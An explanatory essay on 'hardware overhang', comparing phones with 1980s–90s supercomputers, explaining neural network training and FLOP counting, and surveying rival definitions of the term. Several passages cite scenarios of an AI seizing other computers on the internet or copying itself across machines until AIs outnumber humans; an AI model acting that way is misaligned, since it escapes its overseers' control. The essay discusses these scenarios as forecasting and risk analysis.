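# Hardware overhang and the growth of device compute: what comparisons between phones and early-1990s supercomputers show about AI progress

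## The argument and the background it needs

People often show how far computers have come by comparing a smartphone with an old supercomputer, usually the Cray-2, the fastest computer in the world in 1985. BGR's *How Does An '80s Supercomputer Compare To A Modern iPhone?* puts the Cray-2 at 1.9 billion arithmetic operations a second and Apple's iPhone 17 at an estimated 2,070 billion, over a thousand times as many. Fortune (2016) repeated the claim that, in 1985, anyone who wanted the processing power of a high-end phone would have had to buy the Cray-2 for $32 million. The Daily Star's *How your smartphone compares to 1990s supercomputers* uses slightly later machines and describes today's phones as "thousands of times more powerful" than the best supercomputers of more than three decades ago.

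In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) the comparison often serves as the opening of an argument, which runs in four steps:

1. Processing, memory and storage have become vastly cheaper.
2. Researchers knew many AI methods before any machine could run them at a useful size.
3. Cheap hardware therefore made those methods perform far better.
4. More cheap hardware will bring further gains, and if hardware runs ahead of methods, the gains may come suddenly.

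Steps 1 to 3 concern the past, and evidence can settle them: prices for the first, publication dates for the second, and trials of an old method on a new machine for the third. The "therefore" in step 3 needs the most care, because machines were not the only thing that changed. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, name three fundamental factors behind progress: compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a task), data and better algorithms. These factors also affect one another. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, points out that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments in a given time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

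Step 4 is a forecast. Someone can accept the earlier steps and still reject it, for example because chips may stop getting cheaper or because known methods may have little left to gain from bigger machines. The second half of the step, about a sudden gain, is even further removed from the history. In steps 2 and 3, hardware was short because the method existed before the machine it needed. A sudden gain would require plenty of machines to be in place already when somebody finds a method that can use them. Writers call such a surplus a hardware overhang, though they differ on exactly what counts as one.

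Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, made the first step famous with his 1965 prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives the doubling period as two years. Hooker is a prominent advocate of the second step, and she uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available machines and software. Dean (2019), of Google, wrote in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* that many of the field's key ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when computers could apply them only to "small, almost toy-sized problems".

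Evidence for step 3 comes from Danny Hillis, who co-founded the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines in 1983. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, he recalls that his machine was "thousands of times too slow" for neural networks, which he says now run on "pretty much the same algorithms". According to a University of Waterloo lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for decades when few others would, gave four reasons why they failed for so long: computers were millions of times too slow, data sets were thousands of times too small, and researchers made two technical mistakes.

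The best-known statement of the first half of step 4 is in *The Bitter Lesson*, where Sutton (2019) argues that general methods able to use ever more computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. According to Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), Ajeya Cotra turned the idea into a dated forecast by asking when the computation for training an AI system could match that of the human brain. Brundage cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the possibility of a rapid rise in machine intelligence.

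### Algorithms, networks and parameters

An algorithm is a procedure specified exactly enough for a machine to carry out. In most software the programmer writes the rules directly, but for some tasks nobody knows the rules. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a phone that wakes when its owner speaks a certain word. The microphone delivers roughly 44,000 measurements a second, and no programmer can write down which patterns among them amount to the word. So the programmer instead writes a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters. A second program, the learning algorithm, uses examples to find good values for them. The first program, with its parameters fixed, is called a model.

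A neural network is a flexible program of this sort, made of simple units called neurons, after nerve cells. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after a small change such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The weights are the network's parameters. The neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and deep learning uses networks with many layers.

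A very small network shows all the parts. Take a picture of four pixels, two across and two down, in which two neighbouring pixels are lit (1) and the others dark (0). The lit pair forms a bar, and the network has to tell whether the bar is upright or level. Four inputs, one per pixel, feed three neurons in a middle layer. These feed two output neurons, one for "upright" and one for "level", and the larger output is the answer. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 weights into the middle layer and 3 × 2 = 6 into the outputs, 18 parameters in all. (Most real networks give each neuron an extra constant as well, which this one can do without.)

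The following weights work. The first middle neuron adds the two left pixels and subtracts the two right ones, the second does the opposite, and the third adds all four. Negative sums are set to zero, so an upright bar on either side gives 2 in one of the first two neurons and 0 in the other, while a level bar gives 0 in both. The third neuron gives 2 for every bar. The "upright" output adds the first two neurons, and the "level" output subtracts them from the third. For each bar, the correct output is then 2 and the other is 0.

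The middle layer is essential because no weighted sum of the pixels can separate the upright bars from the level ones. The two upright bars together light every pixel exactly once, and so do the two level bars, so any weighted sum has the same total over either pair. No weights can therefore favour "upright" for both upright bars and "level" for both level bars. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) recount how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert explained limits of this kind in 1969 and also noted the remedy, longer chains of intermediate units. Much of the academic work still stopped, which Thompson and colleagues attribute to a lack of computing power. They quote Frank Rosenblatt, who built the first neural networks, as writing in 1960 that the burden on an ordinary computer "soon becomes excessive" as the number of connections grows.

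### Training and inference

The weights of a large network are set by training rather than by hand. The computer starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats the process with the next example, often millions of times.

The hard part is knowing which way to shift each weight. One could nudge the weights one at a time and rerun the network after each nudge, but that would take 18 extra runs for the small network and 60 million for a network of 60 million parameters. Backpropagation gets all the answers from a single sweep, starting at the output and working backwards. Write *E* for the error, *o* for the value of an output neuron, *h* for the value of a middle neuron and *w* for the weight between them. The computer first finds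 how *E* responds to a small change in each output, ∂*E*/∂*o*. Two rules, both from the chain rule of school calculus, do the rest:

- The slope for a weight is the value that came in through it times the slope at the far end: ∂*E*/∂*w* = *h* × ∂*E*/∂*o*.
- The slope for a middle neuron is the sum, over the outputs it feeds, of *w* × ∂*E*/∂*o*.

The computer then uses the second result to apply the first rule to the weights one layer further back, with a slope of zero for any middle neuron whose negative sum became zero. It continues this way, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. Finally, it subtracts from each weight a small multiple of its slope.

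Hooker dates the method's invention to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and the 1980s. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* in Understanding AI.

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an output from a new input, without changing the model's weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as applying what the system learnt during training. A phone that recognises a face in a photograph is doing inference, usually with weights trained on much larger machines.

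### Counting the operations

The unit of calculation is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which Our World in Data defines as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Running the small network forwards takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 2 × 18 = 36 FLOP. By custom, this count leaves out the step that sets negative sums to zero. Training takes more operations, because each example also requires one multiplication to find each weight's slope and one addition to add that slope to a running total. Passing slopes back from the outputs to the middle layer takes two operations for each of the six weights between them. The pixels need no slopes because training doesn't change the picture. The update takes two operations per weight.

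| Stage | Middle layer (12 weights) | Output layer (6 weights) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward run (all that inference needs) | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Slopes for the weights | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Slopes handed back a layer | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Update of the weights | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| One training step | 72 | 48 | 120 |

The research institute Epoch AI found the same pattern when it measured a simple network with a program that counts operations. The backward pass took as many operations as the forward pass in the first layer and twice as many in later ones. The first layer makes little difference in a network with many layers, and updating the parameters adds almost nothing when it happens only once per large batch of examples. Epoch AI and others therefore use a rule of thumb for large models. A language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the forward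 pass and 4 in the backward pass, or 6 in total, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) sets out. Multiplying this by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives the compute for the whole training. Image networks often need far more compute per parameter because they apply the same weights at many places in the picture.

FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP/s measure a speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens the two to a stock and a flow. Many writers use "FLOPS" for the speed, and BGR's "gigaflops" are billions of FLOP/s. The prefix tera- means a trillion, and peta- means a thousand trillion. Dividing the work by the speed gives the time a computation takes. AlexNet, the University of Toronto image-recognition network that set off the present AI boom in 2012, took about 470 petaFLOP to train, according to Our World in Data. A Cray-2 running at 1.9 billion FLOP/s would have needed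 nearly eight years to train it.

This assumes that the Cray always runs at its rated speed. A chip's peak speed is its theoretical maximum, and its sustained speed on real programs is lower. In a worked example, Epoch AI estimates the computation done in 2,500 days on a V100, an Nvidia processor with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, by assuming that it runs at 30 per cent of that peak. The total is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds a day × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

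Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude. According to Our World in Data, PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, took more than 5 million times as much training compute as AlexNet, a difference of between six and seven orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, so a tenfold rise took about five and a half years in the earlier period and about 20 months in the later one.

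### Memory, storage and bandwidth

A computer has to provide memory and storage as well as arithmetic. Memory holds the parameters and intermediate results while a program runs, and on most devices it loses its contents when the power goes off. Storage, such as a disk or the flash chips in a phone, keeps data and finished models permanently, and is cheaper and slower than memory. At four bytes per parameter, a common format, the 18 weights of the small network fill 72 bytes. Lee compares AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters, to a similar document-reading network that Yann LeCun described in 1998, which has 60,000. LeCun's weights would take up 240 kilobytes and AlexNet's 240 megabytes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives 10 megabytes as the typical memory of a computer around 1990, and training needs room for the slopes and intermediate results as well as the weights. Training also needs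 examples, and Lee adds that LeCun could not have found enough images for a network of AlexNet's size even with a big enough supercomputer.

Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a second that a processor can read from memory, can be a tighter limit than the processor's speed. When a network handles one example at a time, each four-byte weight read from memory is used in only two operations, so a processor that runs at 2 trillion FLOP/s would need 4 trillion bytes a second to stay busy. Handling many examples together reduces the bandwidth needed, because each weight is used in more operations each time it is read. Hooker attributes much of the delay in neural networks' success to limited bandwidth between processor and memory. Ordinary processors, which work through instructions one after another, ran out of bandwidth on the large multiplications that such networks require.

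Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips for video games that perform many simple operations in parallel. The games market had already driven down their price, and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits them with speeding up training by a factor of 50 or more. *Dive into Deep Learning* roughly estimates that between 1970 and 2020, the speed of a typical machine grew by ten orders of magnitude and its memory by eight. It concludes that models had to use memory more efficiently, but could use far more computation to find good parameters.

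## What "hardware overhang" means

Writers on AI have used the term "hardware overhang" since at least 2010, along with "computing overhang" and "compute overhang". They all mean that there is more hardware than a newly discovered or newly permitted method needs, but they disagree about what the surplus consists of. Some mean the number of copies of a program that existing machines could run, while others mean the room for better algorithms or for a larger training run.

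### How the term arose

The idea grew out of criticism of forecasts based only on hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument it attributes to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. The premises are that cheap processors will outperform the human brain within a few decades, and that somebody will probably write human-level AI software within two decades after that. The conclusion is that human-level AI should arrive before 2060.

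*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a blog post written the day after the talk, uses the word "overhang", which the paper's abstract does not. In it, Sandberg says that critics usually attack the second premise, because having a fast machine doesn't mean knowing how to write an AI. He and Shulman had looked for evidence that hardware improves AI and found the link "pretty weak, but not non-existent" in many fields. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical rise in machine intelligence. AlexNet, which became the best-known evidence that hardware improves AI, came two years after the post. They suspected that progress depended on rare insights, which extra staff could not speed up. Sandberg suggests that ten thousand people working for one year would probably not achieve more than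 a thousand working for ten.

Sandberg then considers what each view implies about how human-level AI will arrive. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first such system will run at the limit of what its builders can afford, with little left over for more copies, and its growth will depend on the supply of new hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough. Whoever finally writes the software will then have a "hardware overhang" and can immediately run many copies, or a faster or bigger version. An early arrival should therefore be gradual and a late one sudden, and Sandberg thinks it is hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

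Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, described the surplus as larger and more certain. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes him saying that every year without the right algorithm adds to a "massive hardware overhang", so the first AI will probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needs. He also included in the surplus the other computers on the internet, which such an AI might take over.

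The name varied in the following years. In October 2012 contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI risk, wrote most of its entry *Computing Overhang*. The entry cites a 2012 essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) also use the term "computing overhang" in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" to find. By the time somebody finds them, cheap computing power is plentiful, so people or the AIs themselves can copy the software onto many machines, and AIs soon outnumber humans. As in Sandberg's claim, the surplus appears only if the software is late.

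Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, speaks of a "hardware overhang" and places it in a wider account of how quickly an AI might go from human level to far beyond. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. A commenter on the guide questions whether much would be left to buy, arguing that if hardware is cheap and useful, developers will already be using a lot of it before their system reaches human level.

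### Shortage and overhang in a toy case

In a hardware overhang, people have machines that could run a method well but don't know the method. This is the reverse of a hardware shortage, in which they know the method but lack the machines to run it well. Both can be worked out with the same simple assumptions.

Suppose the hardware a developer can afford doubles every two years, starting from one unit in year 0, and one copy of a certain program needs one unit. After *t* years the developer has 2^(*t*/2) units. If somebody finds the method for making the program in year 0, the developer can run one copy. If nobody finds it until year 10, the hardware has doubled five times, and the developer starts with 2⁵ = 32 copies. The last column of the table shows a shortage, where researchers know a different method in year 0 but each copy needs 32 units.

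| Year | Units of hardware | Copies if the one-unit method is found in year 0 | Copies if it is found in year 10 | Copies of a 32-unit method known since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| 12 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 2 |

By year 10 both developers have 32 copies, and they stay level afterwards. The early developer passes through years with one, two and four copies and can learn from each, while the late one goes from none to 32 in a day. Sandberg worries that if AI arrived late in this way, most societies would be unprepared and have little time to make the AIs docile. After this single jump, the number of copies doubles every two years, as it would have anyway.

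The longer software arrives after the hardware it needs, the bigger the jump. At this pace, a thousandfold surplus, about what Tallinn had in mind, requires a delay of twenty years, which gives ten doublings and enough hardware to run 1,024 copies.

The model treats hardware as a single quantity, but if arithmetic speed had grown 32-fold and memory only 16-fold, only 16 copies would fit in memory. It also assumes that hardware grows at the same rate whether or not anyone has found the method. In practice an early success would attract money, as Bostrom expects according to *Superintelligence 6*, and the early developer might well have more than 32 copies by year 10. Finally, 32 copies might not get 32 times as much done. Sandberg assumes that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware, but if research depends on insights that adding people can't speed up, adding copies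 of an AI researcher might not speed them up either.

### What the phone story would need

The story people tell with the phone comparison belongs in the last column of the table. If Hillis's machine was, say, 4,096 times too slow for neural networks, it was 12 doublings short, which means a wait of 24 years at one doubling every two years. The story describes the end of a hardware shortage, which can come gradually as each new generation of machines runs a somewhat larger network than the last.

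The arrival of GPUs does look more like an overhang, because once researchers worked out how to train big networks on these gaming chips, they could buy them cheaply straight away. But the surplus was in a particular type of chip, and the basic learning method was already decades old.

The phone comparison is evidence of an overhang today only if we also assume that some undiscovered method could do important work with far less hardware than people already own. A phone's speed can't establish this, because it doesn't measure how much hardware that method would need.

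The two claims call for opposite experiments. Running an old algorithm on a new machine shows how much a shortage of compute had held the algorithm back, while running a new algorithm on an old machine shows what the old machine could have done if anyone had known how. Only the second experiment can reveal a past overhang, and even a large result would not prove that another one exists now. For an overhang to produce a sudden gain, the new method must also arrive nearly complete, rather than as a series of small improvements, and its discoverers need access to the spare machines.

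### Rival definitions

The toy case follows the definition in *Hardware overhang* (2018) by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. There is an overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. If the software instead comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI is rare for a while. AI Impacts counts only hardware that its owners can and will divert to AI.

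LessWrong instead defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, the speed at which computers solved a benchmark problem in production planning rose by a factor of 43 million. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. The hardware gain is equivalent to doubling every 18 months, and the algorithmic gain to doubling about once a year.

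The example shows that the machines of 1988 could have done much more with the methods of 2003. It is less clear that anyone would have noticed an overhang. Both factors cover 15 years, and if the algorithms improved in many small steps, users would have seen steady progress rather than a leap. By this definition, almost any software improvement means that earlier machines were, in hindsight, underused.

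Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, suggests a third definition, under which an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. If a developer in the toy case has 32 units and has never used more than four for training, it could train on eight times as much hardware without any new discovery. This kind of surplus can come from caution, lack of money or a ban on large runs, as well as from ignorance.

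The fourth definition concerns what happens after a human-level system exists, which is where the first two end. The system's builders will probably have used methods that are far from the best possible. One commenter replying to Stein-Perlman calls the remaining room for improvement a "post-AGI compute overhang", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly human abilities across the board. The commenter first described it as a gap in compute, then corrected this to a gap in intelligence, meaning how much more capable a system could become, with the compute that built the first AGI, once AI had helped to improve the design. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a closely related possibility, a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become dramatically more capable by finding better software for existing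 hardware, so the pace of chip manufacturing does not limit them.

Another use of the term has more to do with who owns the hardware. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes an overhang as an abundance of cheap and powerful hardware for running AI. He worries that as prices fall, small teams with no safety staff could build systems that once only rich companies could afford. In the worst case, anyone could build one on a personal computer. This can happen without a late discovery. In the toy case, the early developer never has an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, but by year 10 the price of a copy has fallen to 1/32 of what it was. McAleese would worry about who else could now afford one.

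### The case for dropping the term

Stein-Perlman argues that people should either avoid the term or define it each time. He cites several published definitions and reports that his friends gave him different answers about what it means. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considers that notion useless because very little hardware would be enough to train a human-level AI with arbitrarily good methods. In his view, the claim that enough hardware exists for some possible method is therefore almost trivially true, and no decision depends on it.

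In reply, one writer defends the concept by asking how likely anyone is to find such a method. People might be one or a few easy insights away from building AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs so far. That would matter a great deal, even though nobody knows the exact likelihood. The writer accepts that this makes the concept harder to reason about.

Another participant lists seven things they use the term for, including breakthroughs by people with little compute ("a couple hackers in a garage"), the chance that researchers have missed easy improvements, the prospects for controlling AI by controlling compute, and the difference between the compute needed to build a system and the compute needed to run it. The list tends to support Stein-Perlman's complaint, and the participant agrees that people should define the term whenever they use it.

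The writer who proposed "post-AGI" overhang also defined a "pre-AGI" one, which exists if researchers could find an algorithm for AGI before they have scaled training up to the largest attainable size. This could be true in two ways. Present algorithms might be enough with more scaling, though less than a Manhattan Project's worth, or they might fall short but researchers could discover an insight that makes up the difference. In the first case, the method is already known and the hardware is attainable, but no one has decided to spend the money.

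Stein-Perlman is right about the unqualified term. In the toy case, the size of the surplus is the available hardware divided by the hardware the method needs, so it can't be determined from the available hardware alone. His own definition avoids this problem by comparing two measurable quantities, the largest run so far and the largest that is quickly possible. But it doesn't cover unknown methods, which were Shulman and Sandberg's central concern.

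### Chess, a new model and idle phones

Three cases show how far the definitions diverge.

| Sense of overhang | Chess programs | A model that has just finished training | A world of idle phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for many copies | Not when a machine first beat the champion | Yes | Only if the system fits on a phone |
| Better algorithms for existing hardware | Yes, in hindsight | Not from the training itself | Only if someone finds such an algorithm |
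| Room for a bigger training run | Does not apply to hand-written programs | Only if the developer had hardware to spare | Hardly |
| Better designs after the first human-level system | By analogy | Depends on later designs | No bearing |

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used chips made specially for chess. Nobody could immediately run thousands of copies, so there was no overhang in AI Impacts' sense. There was an overhang in LessWrong's sense, because newer chess programs play better than older ones on the same computer. This kind of overhang can exist even when a program uses all the computing power available. LessWrong notes that large projects can use whatever computing power they have by searching more deeply, though this is probably not the best use of it.

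Sandberg expected that if hardware was the bottleneck, the first human-level AI would leave little computing power for extra copies. This assumes that building the system takes about as much hardware as running it, which is not true of present models. Training on a vast number of examples takes far more compute than answering one question, so once a model is trained, the same machines can run many copies of it. An overhang in the sense of many copies can therefore appear as soon as a hardware shortage ends, even if software was never delayed. But if the training run used every chip the developer could get, the developer could not also train a bigger model, so there is no overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense.

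Tallinn's remark about an internet's worth of computers would include idle phones, but these can run many copies of a system only if it fits into the memory of one phone, or if many phones can share the work over slow connections. Training a system together is harder. With a network the size of AlexNet, each phone would have to send 240 megabytes of gradients for every shared update. That takes 24 seconds at 10 megabytes a second, unless the phones compress the data, and today's large models have thousands of times as many weights. Stein-Perlman therefore counts the hardware that a laboratory is using or could use if it wanted, rather than the world's total supply.

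## How a phone compares with a supercomputer of the early 1990s

The iPhone 17 is about 35 times faster than the leading supercomputer of 1993, according to a press estimate, but a mid-priced phone from 2021 was about 30 times slower than that supercomputer in a small test. Both figures are defensible, but they measure different operations on different parts of a phone, and neither comes from the test that the supercomputer ran.

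### The supercomputers

In 1993 Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier drew up the first TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Strohmaier expected it to be a one-off, as TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993* recounts. He and Meuer ranked only machines with a measured benchmark result, to keep out any that did not work. The benchmark was Linpack, which measures how long a computer takes to solve a large set of linear equations. The standard method takes about ⅔*n*³ FLOP for *n* equations in *n* unknowns.

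First place went to a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Thinking Machines, the firm that Hillis co-founded, made it. The machine had 1,024 processors and ran Linpack at 59.7 GFLOP/s (billion FLOP/s). TOP500's *CM-5/1024* lists the problem size as 52,224 equations, which takes about 95 trillion FLOP, or nearly 27 minutes at that speed. The machine's peak speed was 131 GFLOP/s, or four operations per processor on every tick of a 32 MHz clock, so it ran Linpack at 46 per cent of its peak.

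By June 1994 two machines had overtaken it, according to TOP500. Intel's XP/S140, at Sandia National Laboratories, led the list with a sustained speed of 143.4 GFLOP/s and a peak of 184. Fujitsu's Numerical Wind Tunnel, at Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, sustained 124.0 GFLOP/s and had a higher peak of 235.8.

Popular comparisons often use machines from other periods, such as the Cray-2 from 1985. Its usually quoted speed of 1.9 GFLOP/s looks like a theoretical peak. Roy Longbottom's *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets* gives its clock speed as 244 MHz. At that speed, four processors that each finish two operations per clock cycle would reach 1.95 GFLOP/s.

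ASCI Red is too late to represent the early 1990s. AgentWiki's *1990s Supercomputer vs Modern Smartphone* presents it as a typical supercomputer of the 1990s, but a list from the Swiss university EPFL dates it to 1997 and gives its speed as 1.34 trillion FLOP/s, 22 times the CM-5's Linpack result. Using ASCI Red instead of the CM-5 would therefore understate the phone's relative speed by a factor of 22.

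### The phones

In 2011, Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, who created the Linpack benchmark, ran it on Apple's iPad 2. The university's Our Tennessee reported that the tablet would match a four-processor Cray-2 and was about ten times as fast as the first iPad. insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* says that his team had so far tested only one of the tablet's two processor cores, and that he expected a final result of 1.5 to 1.65 GFLOP/s. That speed would have kept the iPad 2 on the TOP500 list through 1994, but far below the tenth-fastest machine, which ran at 27.5 GFLOP/s in June 1994.

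Longbottom's phone was a mid-priced Android model from 2021. It reached 1.99 GFLOP/s using one core on a small version of Linpack, which solves 100 equations. Its best speed on another test was 35.7 GFLOP/s. That test used eight threads (parallel streams of instructions) to apply a chain of additions and multiplications to a long list of numbers.

The figure of 2,073 GFLOP/s for the iPhone 17 is much higher, but it is an estimate that BGR took from the comparison site NanoReview. When Hackaday repeated the figure, it confused billions with trillions and wrote that the iPhone had "slightly more" than the Cray-2's 1.9 GFLOP/s. Its readers pointed out the thousandfold error.

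Measured results for current phones are scarcer. Some come from Geekbench, a benchmark program whose users upload their scores. In one entry, the graphics chip in Apple's A19 Pro, the processor of the iPhone 17 Pro, reaches 158.1 GFLOP/s on a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. In an entry from an older version of the program (Geekbench, 2025), the same model of graphics chip reaches only 22.8 GFLOP/s on a test with the same name. The iPhone 18 Pro will not change the comparison much. Its processor cores are 21 to 28 per cent faster than those of the previous model, according to unconfirmed early results in MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Benchmarks Reveal Speed of A20 Pro* (2026).

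There seems to be no published full-size Linpack run on a phone from 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute for a phone's 64-bit speed comes from a laptop chip, Apple's M4 Pro. *Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications* (2025) measured that chip's matrix-multiplication unit at 501 GFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers. PC Gamer notes that the A18 Pro, an iPhone chip, has the same core designs as the M4 but fewer cores.

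| Machine | GFLOP/s | Precision | Benchmark | Peak or sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-2 (1985) | 1.9 | 64-bit | None | Peak |
| CM-5 (1993) | 59.7 | 64-bit | Linpack, 52,224 equations | Sustained |
| CM-5 (1993) | 131 | 64-bit | None | Peak |
| Intel XP/S140 (1994) | 143.4 | 64-bit | Linpack | Sustained |
| Intel XP/S140 (1994) | 184 | 64-bit | None | Peak |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel (1994) | 124.0 | 64-bit | Linpack | Sustained |
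| Numerical Wind Tunnel (1994) | 235.8 | 64-bit | None | Peak |
| iPad 2 (2011) | 1.5–1.65 | Presumably 64-bit | Linpack | Estimate from a test of one core |
| Mid-priced phone (2021) | 1.99 | 64-bit | Linpack, 100 equations, one core | Measured, brief |
| Mid-priced phone (2021) | 35.7 | 32-bit | Additions and multiplications, eight threads | Measured, brief |
| iPhone 17 (2025) | 2,073 | Presumably 32-bit | None | Estimated peak |
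| A19 Pro graphics chip (2025) | 158.1 | 32-bit | Fourier transform | Measured, brief |
| M4 Pro laptop chip | 501 | 64-bit | Matrix instructions, one thread | Measured peak |

### Why two phones differ a thousandfold

The estimate for the iPhone 17 is about 1,040 times Longbottom's Linpack result. His other measurements divide this gap into three steps.

On a single core of the phone, moving from 64-bit Linpack to 32-bit arithmetic that suits the core raises the speed from 1.99 to 12.2 GFLOP/s, a factor of six. Using eight threads instead of one raises it to 35.7 GFLOP/s, a further factor of three. The second gain is less than eightfold because six of the eight cores are slower designs that save power, and the two fast ones slowed down during the test.

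The remaining factor of 58 reflects several differences. The iPhone is newer and more expensive, the estimate presumably describes its graphics chip rather than its processor cores, and the figure is theoretical. The last difference can matter a lot. On a Fourier transform, the A19 Pro's graphics chip reached 158.1 GFLOP/s, which is only 4.4 times as fast as Longbottom's eight threads and a thirteenth of the iPhone 17 estimate. A Fourier transform is a hard test because it moves a lot of data for each operation, and other programs would come closer to the peak. The CM-5 also fell short of its peak, but only by a factor of about two.

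Comparing peak performance with peak performance would be fairer. The iPhone 17's estimated peak is 16 times the CM-5's and nine times the Numerical Wind Tunnel's, although the numbers differ in precision.

### Precision

A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. Linpack needs the extra digits because it solves the equations by repeatedly subtracting multiples of one row from the others, and each subtraction can add a rounding error. In the CM-5's record run, the last number in the matrix changed more than 52,000 times.

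Chips process shorter numbers faster, but the speedup varies by chip. On the PCs that Longbottom tested, 64-bit arithmetic generally ran at half the 32-bit speed. If the same holds for his phone, its 35.7 GFLOP/s would fall to about 18 at 64 bits, less than a third of the CM-5's Linpack speed. The M4 Pro's matrix unit slows down more, from 2,006 GFLOP/s at 32 bits to 501 at 64. Consumer graphics chips tend to be even worse at 64-bit work, as one Hackaday reader points out, so the estimate of 2,073 GFLOP/s is very weak evidence of how fast an iPhone would run Linpack.

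The error grows when the phone's figure counts AI operations. Adobe's *Fast-forward* (2022) credits the iPhone 12 with 11 trillion operations a second and calls it about 5,000 times as fast as the Cray-2. That figure matches the rate Apple advertised for the phone's neural engine, a part of the chip that runs neural networks at low precision. Such ratings are a poor guide even to the engine's speed. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) describes the 5.5 trillion FLOP/s that people derive from Apple's advertised 8-bit rating as a convention rather than a measured limit. Measurements at 16 bits gave 4.8 trillion FLOP/s on one large matrix multiplication, and about 12 trillion with a method that cancels out the fixed time needed to start each job.

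Low precision is often good enough for neural networks, though. In a Geekbench (2025) entry for an iPhone 17 Pro, an image-recognition test processed 435 pictures a second with 32-bit numbers and 3,130 with 16-bit numbers, with an accuracy rating of 100 per cent both times. The rating fell to 97 per cent with even shorter numbers. Halving the size of the numbers would not normally make the test seven times faster, so the 32-bit version may have run on another part of the chip.

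Whether to count low-precision operations therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. A phone's low-precision speed can show that it would run a neural network faster than a CM-5, but not that it would simulate the weather faster. A neural network on the CM-5 wouldn't have needed 16 digits of precision either, and the machine's 64-bit speed is a fair minimum for its speed with less precise numbers.

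### Heat

A phone has no fan, so it can't sustain its top speed for long. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) reports that, when running a language model repeatedly, a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost 15 per cent of its peak speed and an iPhone lost 41.5 per cent. The one-second pauses between runs were too short for the phones to cool. Beebom's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Tested* reports that in a graphics stress test, a Realme GT7 Pro's slowest round ran at 83.3 per cent of the speed of its fastest.

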